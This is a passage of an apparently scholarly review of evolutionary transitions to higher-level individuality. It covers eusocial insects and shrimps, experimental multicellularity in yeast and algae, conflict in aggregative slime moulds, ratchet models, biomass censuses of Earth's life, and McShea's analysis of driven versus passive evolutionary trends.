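Hughes and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2008 with data on how many males the females mate with in 267 species of eusocial wasps, ants and bees. By their count, eusociality had arisen nine times among these insects, and they had data for eight of those lineages. Their reconstruction indicated that in all eight, females originally mated with one male. Queens that mate with many males, as honeybee queens do, evolved later. Frequent multiple mating occurs only in lineages whose workers have lost the ability to mate and replace the queen. By that point, the workers cannot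 easily go back to breeding alone, even if the relatedness between them falls.

*One Giant Leap* (Wilson, 2008) explains insect colonies as a way to defend nests near a dependable food supply, and treats close relatedness as a consequence of living together rather than a cause of eusociality. This view is hard to reconcile with the order of events, because it gives no reason for multiple mating to appear only after workers had lost their independence.

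Snapping shrimps also fit the idea that family groups come before eusociality. Guenzel (2017) reports in *Independent Evolutionary Origins of Complex Sociality in Marine Life* that a comparison of more than 30 species suggested that eusocial shrimps evolved only from species that live in pairs, when the young stayed with their parents. Some other species live in large groups of often unrelated shrimps that share breeding more evenly, and none of these became eusocial.

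However, all 267 species that Hughes and colleagues tested were eusocial, so the test could not show how many monogamous lineages stayed solitary. Lineages that stayed solitary are also central to a dispute over mathematical models of eusociality. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, concluded from such models that relatedness has a causal effect. A response, *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, argues that relatedness cannot explain which species became eusocial, because thousands of species have the same relatedness between mothers and offspring and very few became eusocial. Both points can be true, since monogamy may be necessary for eusociality without being enough.

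Timing may be another condition, because a daughter can help her mother only if she becomes an adult while the mother is still breeding. In many wasps and bees, the young wait out the bad season as larvae, which makes this overlap less likely. Da Silva (2021) found that 14 of 15 lineages of wasps and bees lost this larval dormancy before they became eusocial or at about the same time. The pattern may partly follow from the definition of eusociality, which includes mothers living with their adult daughters.

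### Is a colony a risky way to start?

By Fu and colleagues' count, bees have gone back to solitary life at least nine times, nearly twice as often as they became eusocial. Their explanation is that a eusocial lineage can have more offspring on average and still be more likely to die out.

In their model, a solitary female produces daughters at rate *b*₀ and dies at rate *d*₀, so she has *b*₀/*d*₀ daughters on average. The model does not include fathers or relatedness. If the average is above 1, the chance that her whole lineage eventually dies out is *d*₀/*b*₀. For an average of three daughters, the chance is one in three. Some lineages still die out because the founder or her first few descendants happen to die early.

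A eusocial queen starts alone, with the same rates as a solitary female. Some of her daughters stay as workers. Once the colony reaches a threshold size, she breeds faster, at rate *b*, and dies more slowly, at rate *d*. If she dies, the whole colony dies with her. In the simplest version, the threshold is two: the queen and one worker. Her average number of daughters that leave to found colonies exceeds the solitary female's average when

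*b*/*d* > 1 + *b*₀/*d*₀

but her lineage is less likely to die out only when

*b*/*d* > (*b*₀/*d*₀)(1 + *b*₀/*d*₀)

If a solitary female averages three daughters, *b*/*d* has to exceed 4 for a queen to average more founding daughters than that, and 12 for her lineage to have a lower risk of dying out. Suppose *b*/*d* is 6 and the queen's first daughter always stays. The queen has a one in four chance of dying before that daughter arrives. Queens who survive this stage average six founding daughters, which makes the overall average 4.5. But the lineage dies out with probability 1/4 + 1/6, or about 42 percent, compared with 33 percent for the solitary lineage.

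A higher threshold makes the problem worse. If the queen needs two workers before she benefits, and a solitary female averages more than about 1.62 daughters, no advantage can make the eusocial lineage less likely to die out than the solitary one. Even if reaching the threshold made the queen immortal, she would too often die before then. With an average of two daughters, for example, the eusocial lineage would die out 56 percent of the time and the solitary one 50 percent.

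Field and Toyoizumi (2019), in *The evolution of eusociality*, object that young eusocial lineages do not work this way. In wasps and bees without fixed castes, a worker normally takes over when the queen dies. The first worker also helps at once, by guarding the nest and fetching food, and each further worker adds to the colony's output. When Field and Toyoizumi changed either assumption in the model, eusocial lineages had more offspring and a lower risk of dying out than solitary ones. The result held when they made both changes and also allowed workers to die, which puts the colony at a disadvantage.

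Field and Toyoizumi's objection is convincing as a description of early colonies, but their result depends partly on the numbers they chose. In their main example, each worker raises the colony's birth rate by 0.165, while a solitary female reproduces at a rate of only 0.12. Even the first worker therefore adds more by helping than it could produce alone, and the model does not show how often this is true of real insects. If they are right, eusociality is rare mainly because helpers seldom have this advantage, rather than because colonies are inherently risky.

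## Why do most groups never become individuals?

Among both cells and animals, far more lineages have formed groups than have become higher-level individuals. Biologists can watch the early steps of a transition in microbes, which pass through thousands of generations in a few years. In experiments, groups of cells often evolve within months, but so far none has become an individual.

### How easily groups form

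A cell of baker's yeast reproduces by growing a bud, which normally separates and lives alone. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten identical populations of this yeast in tubes of nutrient broth. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, or after the first week spun them briefly in a centrifuge, and then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh broth. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured clumps. After 60 transfers, branching, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations.

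Snowflake yeast grow in clusters because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, this takes a single mutation, the loss of the gene *ACE2*, and the clusters can evolve in as little as seven days. They had a 34 percent fitness advantage over single cells under daily settling, but appeared to do about 10 percent worse without it.

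Other yeast experiments gave equally consistent results. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, all ten populations of a dairy yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, formed clusters within about 70 generations of selection for fast settling. In *Improved use of a public good*, all ten populations of baker's yeast grown on scarce sucrose evolved clumps. Yeast digests sucrose outside the cell, so a lone cell loses most of the resulting sugars, but cells in a clump catch some of what their neighbours lose. That experiment used a strain with about 100 times the normal mutation rate to speed up evolution.

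Algae have evolved clusters less predictably. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single-celled green alga with no multicellular ancestors. In *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle* (2013), Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues selected ten populations for fast settling over 219 days, and only one formed clusters. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* (2019), Herron, Borin and colleagues instead used a predator, the single-celled *Paramecium*, which filters small prey from the water. After 50 weeks, two of the five populations with predators had evolved clusters, and none of the populations without predators had. The clusters gave protection against a different predator, a rotifer, which ate single-celled strains about two and a half times as fast as clustered ones.

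| Organism | What favoured groups | Duration | Populations that evolved groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | Fast settling | 60 transfers | 10 of 10 |
| Dairy yeast | Fast settling | About 70 generations | 10 of 10 |
| Baker's yeast | Scarce sucrose | 25 to 35 transfers | 10 of 10 |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Fast settling | 219 days (about 315 generations) | 1 of 10 |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Predation | 50 weeks (about 750 generations) | 2 of 5 |
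| *Chlorella* | Predation | Within 100 generations | About 70 percent |

Ancestry may explain part of the difference. *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast* reports that the last common ancestor of the two main yeast groups was probably multicellular, and that single-celled yeasts evolved from it repeatedly. Baker's yeast may have kept some of the machinery for living in groups. *Chlamydomonas* inherited less of this machinery, although it does form temporary clumps under stress, so it is probably the better guide to how readily a lineage forms lasting groups for the first time. Most of its populations failed to form them even under strong selection.

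Natural conditions also favor groups less consistently than these experiments do. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes settling as a convenient way to select for size, not an imitation of any particular environment. *Selective drivers of simple multicellularity* (Tong, Bozdag and Ratcliff, 2022) lists ten possible advantages of simple groups, including resisting stress and reaching scattered food, but adds that some larger predators prefer colonies to single cells.

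### The long-running yeast experiment

In 2018, the biologist Ozan Bozdag began an experiment to find out how far snowflake yeast could evolve. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) describes the first 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. The researchers deleted the gene *ACE2* so that all 15 populations formed clusters from the start. Five populations could not use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could use it but did not have to.

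All five populations that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, while the ten that used oxygen stayed microscopic. In those five, the average cluster radius grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, and the average number of cells per cluster from about 100 to about 450,000. The cells became longer and the clusters' branches tangled, so a cluster held together even when links between cells broke. The clusters had been weaker than gelatin and became as tough as wood.

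Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations to day 1,000 in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*. In all ten, yeast with a doubled genome had taken over within the first 100 days. Doubling produces larger, longer cells, which form larger clusters. Bozdag has since reported that the experiment has run for more than 1,500 days, or 7,500 generations.

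West and colleagues set two conditions for a completed transition, mutual dependence and negligible conflict. Even the largest snowflake yeast clusters fall well short of meeting both. Conflict within them is low, but their cells show little sign of depending on each other. Cells deep inside a large cluster have the same size and shape as those at its surface. When Ratcliff and colleagues took early snowflakes apart with an enzyme, each cell they tracked grew into a new cluster.

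They did find one simple division of labour. Some cells die, and the dead cells seem to act as weak points where small pieces can break off and grow into new clusters. In pieces that contained dead cells, the cell at the break was dead 76 percent of the time, against the 6 percent expected by chance. Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues found that genetically identical yeast from such experiments can switch at random between forms (*Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection*, 2025). This variation could be a starting point for specialised cells.

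### Conflict among cells that gather

In snowflake yeast, all the cells in a branch descend from the cell at its base, so a branch that breaks off is a clone apart from new mutations. This keeps internal conflict low. Groups that form when separate cells come together lack this protection.

*Evolution of Multicellular Complexity in The Dictyostelid Social Amoebas* (Kin and Schaap, 2021) describes how the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* builds its fruiting body. Up to 100,000 cells gather into a slug, which can crawl to a good spot and build a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, so only the spores can leave descendants. Mutants called cheats, whose cells mostly become spores, therefore gain at the expense of the other cells in their group.

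Cheats do worse in organisms that grow from a single cell than in aggregative species, whose groups form when separate cells come together. Suppose one cell in a hundred is a cheat. If each offspring grows from a single cell, about one offspring in a hundred consists entirely of cheats, which do badly because they have no cooperators to exploit. In an aggregative species, the cheat's descendants scatter and can join new groups of cooperators each time conditions turn harsh.

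In *Multicellularity in animals*, Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) think this is why *Dictyostelium* cells have never become obligate members of their groups. The cells can sort themselves by kinship to some extent, but Howe and colleagues doubt that such mechanisms could ever suppress conflict enough for a transition.

Conflict may not be the whole explanation. Relatedness within wild groups of *D. discoideum* averages 0.98. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours self-sacrifice there if the benefit is more than 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times the cost, barely above the threshold of 1 for clones. Another obstacle may be that the group doesn't feed. Its cells grow and multiply only while they live alone, so a lineage that gave up the solitary stage would first need a way to eat as a group.

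Mixed groups can also have advantages. Tong, Bozdag and Ratcliff cite experiments in which slugs made from several *Dictyostelium* clones were larger than slugs made from one, and could travel farther despite internal conflict. In the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, different strains from the same fruiting body often produce more spores together than apart. For organisms like these, forming groups only when it helps may work better than staying in one permanently.

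Clonal growth doesn't keep outside cells from joining a group either. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, single cells of the dairy yeast attach to snowflake clusters of the same species. The single cells survive the settling because they sink with the clusters, and they grow faster than the cells that formed the clusters.

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares the two ways of forming groups most directly. Its experiment used 20 populations of snowflake yeast and 20 of a strain whose separate cells clump together, and selected all 40 daily for fast growth and fast settling. The clumping yeast adapted almost entirely through faster cell growth, while the snowflake yeast adapted mainly through clusters that survived settling better. Selection therefore acted mostly on cells in the clumping yeast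 and on groups in the snowflake yeast.

### Clonal groups go further

The same pattern appears across living species. In 2013, Roberta Fisher, Charlie Cornwallis and Stuart West found that obligate multicellularity is associated with clonal groups, and that obligate lineages have more cell types than facultative ones. Fisher and colleagues later used the same data, on 139 species, to test whether the environment also mattered. The 14 independent origins of multicellularity in the data divide as follows.

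| How groups form | Where multicellularity arose | Lineages | Became obligate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clonal | Water | 8 | 6 |
| Clonal | Land | 2 | 1 |
| Aggregative | Land | 4 | 0 |

Seven of the ten clonal lineages became obligate, and none of the four aggregative ones did. If the seven obligate cases were distributed at random among the 14 lineages, all seven would be clonal about one time in 29.

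But every lineage that arose in water is clonal, so it is hard to separate the effect of clonality from that of water. The biologist John Tyler Bonner suggested that water favors clonality because currents carry cells apart. Cells in water have to stay attached after dividing to form a group, whereas cells on land can crawl together. On land, one of the two clonal lineages is obligate and none of the four aggregative lineages are, which is too few to show anything. That one obligate lineage is the fungi, which Fisher and colleagues found hard to classify as clonal or aggregative, and as terrestrial or aquatic. The case for clonality therefore depends on the experiments and Hamilton's rule as well as on these counts.

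West and colleagues concluded in 2015 that most cooperative groups are not on their way to becoming higher-level individuals, because the benefits that bring members together do not end the conflict between them. Slime moulds that form from scattered cells can cooperate for hundreds of millions of years without coming any closer to being individuals. West and colleagues also found that other ways of limiting conflict, such as favouring kin within the group or suppressing competitors, played only a minor part at many important points in past transitions.

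Animals can survive as individuals without a regular single-cell stage. Howe and colleagues point out that many animals reproduce by budding or splitting, so their offspring start from large pieces of the parent's body instead of a single cell. Some strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* have reproduced only by splitting for decades in laboratories, and seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. But these worms descend from animals that were already individuals, so they don't show that a loose group could become an individual without a regular single-cell stage.

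The single-cell stage may be easy to acquire. In the one *Chlamydomonas* population that evolved clusters under settling selection, the clusters reproduced by releasing single swimming cells. Ratcliff and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 64 cells would leave the most surviving offspring this way. Larger offspring were more likely to survive settling, but a cluster could make many more single-celled ones. A lineage can therefore gain this stage's protection from conflict as a by-product of having more offspring.

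### The cost of size

Larger groups have less surface area for their volume. For a sphere, the ratio is 3 divided by the radius, so when yeast clusters grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, their surface area per unit of volume fell 27-fold. Food and oxygen enter through the surface and diffuse inwards, so cells in the middle may not get enough. In the original yeast experiment, large clusters grew more slowly than small ones.

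This disadvantage probably explains why clusters stayed small in the oxygen-using populations, which had only about a quarter of the oxygen in today's air. Cells that get oxygen benefit from it, but in a large cluster it reaches few of the inner cells, so small clusters grow faster. Yeast that cannot use oxygen doesn't get this advantage from staying small.

Yeast cells that live without oxygen still need food, and *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* explains how large clusters of them get enough to keep growing. Once a cluster passes a threshold size, its cells consume nutrients fast enough to change the density of the liquid around them, which creates currents that bring in fresh food. The cluster can then grow exponentially, so the proportion of its cells still reproducing doesn't fall as it gets bigger. Some simple groups can therefore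 overcome the limits of diffusion without evolving anything like blood vessels.

Size alone doesn't produce specialised cells, however. Across 126 species, Fisher and colleagues found that a body with ten times as many cells has, on average, only about 29 percent more cell types. Among species with more than about 63,000 cells, the increase is about 17 percent.

### Going back to single life

If one mutation can create a group, another may be able to undo it. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, some mutants stick together and colonise the surface of a liquid. When reaching the surface brings no benefit, they are 20 percent less fit than ordinary cells. Selection would then favour any mutant that went back to living alone.

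In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (2016), Libby, Conlin and colleagues modelled how a group might get past this danger. They call a change a ratchet if it makes returning to single life either less beneficial or less likely. Their model has two kinds of cell, group cells and single cells, and an environment that favours one kind at a time. The favoured kind starts with a fitness of 1 and the other with 1 − *c*. Cells occasionally switch kind by mutation.

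The first type of ratchet works like this:

1. While the environment favours groups, group cells spread and acquire helpful mutations. Mutations worth *s* in total raise their fitness to 1 + *s*. They also help group cells in the other environment, but only by a fifth as much.
2. The same mutations are harmful to a cell on its own. If a group cell switches back to single life, it keeps them, and its fitness is lower by *s*.
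3. The environment changes to favour single cells. Group cells now have a fitness of 1 − *c* + *s*/5, and cells that go back have 1 − *s*. The advantage of going back has shrunk from *c* to *c* − 1.2*s*.
4. Once *s* is larger than *c*/1.2, going back no longer pays in either environment.

If *c* is 0.1, this happens when *s* reaches about 0.083. An average helpful mutation in the model adds about 0.029 to *s*, so three are enough. If the mutations did no harm to single cells, the advantage of going back would be *c* − *s*/5, and it would take 17 or 18 average mutations to remove it.

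The second type of ratchet makes switching back rarer. While the environment favours groups, the single cells a group produces are largely wasted. If they leave no descendants, and each division of a group cell produces a single cell with probability *p*, the population grows by a factor of 2 − *p* per step instead of 2. When *p* is 0.1, the population after ten steps is about 40 percent smaller than it would have been without switching. Selection therefore favours mutations that prevent the switch. The two ratchets reinforce each other, because groups that seldom switch back have longer to acquire mutations that make switching harmful.

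The ratchet can fail if group life puts cells at too great a disadvantage at the start. When Libby and colleagues raised this disadvantage, *c*, from 0.1 to 0.5, harmful side effects on single cells made no difference within the period they simulated. They also assumed that mutations that help cells in a group harm cells living alone. That is plausible for a cell that depends on its neighbours for food, but less so for one that only sticks to them.

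In experiments, simple groups have persisted without the selection that produced them. Ratcliff and colleagues grew snowflake yeast for 35 transfers without selecting for settling and saw no single-celled strains take over. The multicellular *Chlamydomonas* kept its clusters for four years without predators. One reason may be that restoring a broken gene is harder than breaking it.

The later changes are easier to reverse. In the long-running experiment, selection for size had maintained the yeast's doubled genomes for nearly 5,000 generations. Tong and colleagues took yeast from day 1,000 and grew 40 populations on a solid surface, where smaller clusters do better. Within 70 days, 22 of the populations had lost some of the extra DNA, and nine had returned to roughly the original amount.

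### Why bacteria never built complex bodies

Bacteria have had more time than any other organisms to get past these obstacles, but none has evolved a body with several tissues. *The Order of Trait Emergence in the Evolution of Cyanobacterial Multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Landan and colleagues, 2020) describes the cyanobacteria's transition to multicellularity as the oldest known. *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event* places it late in the Archean eon, which ended 2.5 billion years ago. Some of these bacteria did evolve specialised cells. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzymes that capture nitrogen from the air, so some cells in a filament capture nitrogen while the rest photosynthesise.

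*Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity* reports that bacteria in the laboratory evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, so difficulty forming large groups is probably not what stopped bacterial groups from becoming individuals. The American Society for Microbiology's *Why Eukaryotes Evolved Complex Multicellularity, Not Bacteria* (2024) discusses two other explanations.

The first concerns the control of genes. Eukaryotes wrap their DNA around proteins called histones, and chemical changes to the histones can switch off whole stretches of DNA. The pattern can persist when a cell divides, as it must in a body with different tissues. Biologists found in 2017 that a sponge, one of the simplest animals, has much of the control system that more complex animals use. The system is therefore very old among animals, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that bacteria could have evolved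 a substitute.

A second explanation involves genetic drift, the random change in how common different genes are. When cells live in groups, fewer independent units reproduce, so chance has more influence. Bacterial genomes tend to lose genes under drift, while eukaryotic genomes tend to gain DNA that evolution can later use. Bacteria that form groups may therefore lose DNA from which greater complexity could evolve. A comparison of almost 200 species of cyanobacteria only partly supports this idea. Multicellular species had more than twice as many broken genes as single-celled ones, as the theory predicts. But species with more adaptations to multicellular life also had larger genomes, so drift had evidently not shrunk them overall.

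*Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* proposes that energy limits how complex bacteria can become. Different bacteria have evolved many features of complex cells, including internal membranes, giant size and other bacteria living inside them, but never all together. Selection for small genomes and fast reproduction removes genes that bacteria do not immediately need. On this view, eukaryotes escaped this pressure because mitochondria supplied enough energy to maintain a much larger genome.

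These explanations are compatible, and comparing living species can do little to show which of them are right. Every complex multicellular group inherited histones, mitochondria and an expandable genome from the same eukaryotic ancestor, so counting more complex eukaryotes doesn't reveal which of the inherited features mattered.

### Missing failures

Biologists know of a far larger share of the groups that became individuals than of those that didn't, because small clumps of soft cells seldom fossilize, and lineages that went back to living as single cells can look as if they had always lived that way.

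One possible failure did leave fossils. *Rhizome of life, catastrophes, sequence exchanges, gene creations, and giant viruses* describes organisms up to 12 centimetres long that lived in what is now Gabon 2.1 billion years ago and then disappeared. They may have been multicellular, but little is known about their biology. If they were, their large size did not keep them from dying out, and smaller multicellular organisms from the same period would be much easier to miss.

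Living failures are also easy to overlook. Fisher and colleagues think they undercounted facultative lineages, because biologists still classify many species that form temporary groups as single-celled. Baker's yeast is often classified this way. Seven of their 14 multicellular lineages are obligate, but if another 86 facultative lineages had died out, reverted or gone unnoticed, the true share would be 7 percent rather than half. Some extinct obligate lineages must be missing too, but their larger bodies would have made them more likely to leave fossils.

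Published experiments probably have a similar bias. Herron and colleagues write that multicellularity has surely failed to evolve in many experiments with microbes, and biologists have little reason to report the absence of a trait they weren't looking for.

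## How much of life stayed single-celled or solitary?

Many lineages never formed lasting groups. Most major lineages of eukaryotes are still entirely single-celled, and single cells far outnumber multicellular organisms. But multicellular organisms make up about 85 percent of the mass of living matter on Earth, and almost all of that is land plants. Only about 2 percent of insect species are social, but ants and termites probably make up at least a third of total insect mass.

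### Lineages, species and individuals

Macmillan's textbook chapter reports a survey that divided the eukaryotes into 119 major groups. In 83 of them, or 70 percent, every species is single-celled. The other 36 each include some multicellular forms. The chapter names no source for the survey, which matters because the percentage depends on where biologists draw the boundaries between groups. Dividing the eukaryotes into lineages of roughly comparable age gives only 35 to 55 groups. Animals, with a million or more named species, count as one group, and an obscure set of parasites may too.

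The 70 percent figure probably understates how much of life stayed single-celled. It leaves out bacteria and archaea, nearly all of which live as single cells, and many of the 36 partly multicellular groups consist mostly of single-celled species. According to *The Evolution of Aggregative Multicellularity and Cell–Cell Communication in the Dictyostelia*, eukaryotes as a whole are genetically much more diverse than all their multicellular forms combined, so single-celled groups account for much of that diversity.

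Some lineages became large without becoming multicellular. In six groups that Macmillan lists, the nucleus divides repeatedly but the cell does not, which produces one big cell with many nuclei. Some of these cells, found on the deep seafloor, are 10 to 20 centimetres long. None of the six groups seems to have had multicellular ancestors, and none has produced complex multicellular descendants.

Multicellular lineages also vary greatly in how many species they produce and how long they last. *The Acrasis kona genome and developmental transcriptomes reveal deep origins* counts eight known origins of multicellularity in which separate cells gather. Most involve only a few closely related species whose nearest relatives do not gather, which suggests that such lineages seldom last long. The slime moulds related to *Dictyostelium* are the main exception, with over 150 species and an age of 300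 to 600 million years. By contrast, multicellularity in which cells stay together after dividing gave rise to at least five large, ancient clades.

Nobody knows what share of species are single-celled. Most named species are multicellular, and insects alone account for about a million. But biologists have named very few microbes, and *Biodiversity restated* cites an estimate of between 10⁶ and 10²³ kinds of bacteria and archaea. Single-celled species would be a minority at the low end of that range and nearly all species at the high end.

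The count of individuals is much more one-sided. *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* (2018) estimates that 2 to 6 × 10²⁹ microbial cells live under the continents. Eight billion people with about 30 trillion cells each have 2.4 × 10²³ cells in total, roughly a millionth of the lower estimate. In *The sizes of life*, Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues (2023) matched the total mass of each major group of organisms to its range of body sizes and found that organisms ten times as heavy are, on average, about eight times as rare.

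Most life was also single-celled in the past. *The geologic history of primary productivity* estimates that 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived, and cyanobacteria probably contributed more of them than any other group.

### What living things weigh

In a count of individuals, a bacterium counts as much as an oak. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) instead used hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of each kingdom. They included only carbon, because organisms vary so much in water content, and gave the results in gigatons of carbon (Gt C), or billions of tonnes.

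| Group | Body | Mass (Gt C) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | Nearly all multicellular | 450 | 1.2-fold |
| Bacteria | Nearly all single-celled | 70 | 10-fold |
| Fungi | Mostly multicellular | 12 | 3-fold |
| Archaea | Nearly all single-celled | 7 | 13-fold |
| Protists (other eukaryotes) | Mostly single-celled | 4 | 4-fold |
| Animals | All multicellular | 2 | 5-fold |
| Viruses | Not cells | 0.2 | 20-fold |
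| Total | | About 550 | 1.7-fold |

Plants, fungi and animals add up to 464 Gt C, or about 85 percent of all biomass. Unless the estimate for bacteria is far too low, most life by mass is therefore multicellular, contrary to the common claim that most life is single-celled. The bacteria estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 7 to 700 Gt C, and the upper end exceeds the mass of plants. Bar-On and colleagues put the probability that plants have the most biomass at about 90 percent.

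Later work has strengthened the case for plants by lowering estimates of the mass of bacteria and archaea. Most bacteria live deep underground, where researchers mainly count the cells floating in groundwater and have to guess how many more cling to the rock. *A glimpse of the paleome in endolithic microbial communities* reports that the assumed ratio of clinging to floating cells ranges from 1 to 10,000. *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* found that groundwater counts predict the total number of cells poorly. Using measurements from around the world, it estimated that all bacteria and archaea weigh 23 to 31 Gt C, less than half of the 77 in the table. Tekwa and colleagues used 27 Gt C for those underground. With these lower figures, the multicellular share rises to about 94 percent.

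Plants outweigh bacteria even when the least active parts of both are left out, with about 150 Gt C of roots and leaves compared with 9 Gt C of bacteria. This comparison excludes stems and trunks, which make up about 70 percent of plant mass and are mostly wood, little of which is living cells. It also excludes the roughly 90 percent of bacterial mass that is deep underground, where cells are nearly inactive and may take anywhere from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves.

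Bar-On and colleagues reached the figure of 150 Gt C in two ways. Data on how plants divide their mass between organs suggested that roots and leaves make up about 30 percent of plant mass. Separate estimates of the world's roots and leaves added up to about 160 Gt C. Roots contain some lifeless supporting material, so 150 is still a generous figure. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90 percent of all plant carbon as lifeless wood, which would leave 45 Gt C. The lead almost disappears only if leaves alone count, at about 15 Gt C. That measure is too strict, because roots contain living cells that take up water and nutrients.

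Standing mass also understates how much small organisms do. Marine plankton, most of them single-celled, carry out nearly half of the world's photosynthesis but make up less than 1 percent of its living mass. They can do this because they grow, reproduce and die within days, while a tree keeps its trunk for decades or centuries.

### The sea, and the world before land plants

Microbes make up about 70 percent of the living mass in the sea on Bar-On and colleagues' figures. A closer study, *The Biomass Composition of the Oceans* (Bar-On and Milo, 2019), puts the share of single-celled organisms at about two-thirds, but it leaves out mangroves and salt marshes because seawater covers them only part of the time. Tekwa and colleagues included mangroves, which weigh 3.5 Gt C, about as much as all the single-celled life in the sea. This lowers the single-celled share to a little over a third on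 their figures, though the open sea is still mostly microbial by mass.

Bar-On and Milo attribute the contrast with land to competition for light. A taller plant shades its neighbours, so natural selection favours trunks, which are heavy. Algae in open water can reach the light by floating, and small ones absorb nutrients faster for their volume.

Land plants are also recent. They appeared about 470 million years ago and probably came to dominate the world's biomass only between 380 and 300 million years ago, so they have dominated it for roughly the last tenth of the history of life. In *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass*, McMahon and Parnell estimated the biomass before then, from 2 billion to 400 million years ago.

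| Habitat | Before land plants (Gt C) | With land plants, before human clearing (Gt C) |
|---|---|---|
| Under the continents | 2–20 | 20–200 |
| Under the seafloor | 5–10 | 10 |
| Water | 1.5–3.5 | 3–8.5 |
| Soil | 0.5–5 | 15 |
| Land plants | 0 | 980 |

On these figures, all life before land plants contained about 9 to 39 Gt of carbon, and most of it was microbes underground. Underground life outweighed surface life by up to 15 times, although the two were about equal at the low end of the range. The estimate for life under the continents is the weakest, because McMahon and Parnell had no direct evidence for it and assumed a tenth of today's amount, which they considered conservative.

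Single-celled life thus outweighed multicellular life for most of Earth's history, and would still do so today without plants. In the 2018 census, fungi and animals total about 14 Gt C, while bacteria, archaea and protists total 81. If the lower estimates for microbes are right, the second figure falls to about 31. Multicellularity arose dozens of times, but only one of those lineages, plants, accounts for its dominance by mass.

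### Social and solitary insects

Social insects appear to be another case of a few lineages that became very abundant. The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson popularised the claim that these insects make up about 2 percent of insect species but more than half of insect mass. The best-known evidence is a census published in 1973, which found that ants and termites made up about a third of all animal mass in a rainforest near Manaus, Brazil. Termites are especially common in the tropics, so one Amazonian forest is a poor sample of the world.

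Global estimates came much later. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues combined counts from hundreds of studies and estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, containing about 0.012 Gt C. The 2018 census estimated about 0.05 Gt C for termites and 0.2 for all land arthropods, which include spiders, mites and millipedes as well as insects. By these estimates, ants and termites make up about 30 percent of land arthropods by mass.

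Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues made a broader estimate in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), using data from about 500 sites. They put the dry mass of soil arthropods at about 200 million tonnes, of which termites make up 40 percent and ants 10 percent. Arthropods above ground bring the total to about 300 million tonnes, so ants and termites account for about a third.

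Ants and termites must make up a larger share of insects alone, since the total includes many animals that are not insects. If those other animals weigh 100 million tonnes, for example, ants and termites make up half of the insect total. The old claim is therefore plausible but unproven. The total for land arthropods could be from 100 to 500 million tonnes, and the part above ground is especially uncertain.

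Even if the claim is right, it exaggerates the success of superorganisms, because workers in some termite species can still become breeders. Solitary animals are far more numerous. Mites and springtails, tiny wingless relatives of insects, make up about 95 percent of the 10¹⁹ arthropods in the soil. Ants and termites weigh about as much as humanity, or roughly 0.01 percent of the weight of all life.

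### Is there a drive towards larger individuals?

The maximum depth of nesting among organisms has increased over time. Life began with simple cells, which later gave rise to eukaryotic cells, then multicellular bodies and finally colonies of animals. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea showed in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994) why a rising maximum is not enough to establish that something drives organisms towards deeper nesting.

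McShea distinguished driven trends, in which increases are more likely than decreases whatever a lineage's current level, from passive trends, in which the two are equally likely but lineages start near a lower limit. No free-living organism can be less than one cell, so lineages that begin as single cells can only stay at that level or move up. The maximum level then rises even without a bias toward increases.

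To illustrate the difference, suppose 10,000 lineages start at level 1. In the passive version, each has a 10 percent chance of moving up a level at every step and a 10 percent chance of moving down, but none can go below level 1. In the driven version, the chance of moving up is 30 percent and the chance of moving down is still 10 percent. The average results after four steps are as follows.

| Level | Lineages, passive | Lineages, driven |
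|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 81 |
| 4 | 33 | 675 |
| 3 | 420 | 2,250 |
| 2 | 2,532 | 3,774 |
| 1 | 7,014 | 3,220 |

Both versions reach level 5. But in the passive version, 70 percent of lineages are still at the bottom level, while in the driven one, level 2 has become the most common. Over many more steps, the bottom level would lose lineages in both versions, but it would remain the most common level in the passive one and become nearly empty in the driven one.

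One of McShea's tests is whether the minimum level has risen. It has not, since bacteria are still single cells and the most numerous organisms. This counts against a strong drive acting on all of life, but a weak drive could leave many lineages at the bottom for a very long time. Even in the driven version above, almost a third of lineages are at the bottom level after four steps.

Another test is to examine a subgroup that started far above the lower limit. If its members also spread mostly upwards, the limit cannot be the reason. This works well for body size, which varies continuously, but poorly for levels of organisation, because there are only about four levels and few lineages have risen high enough to form a useful sample.

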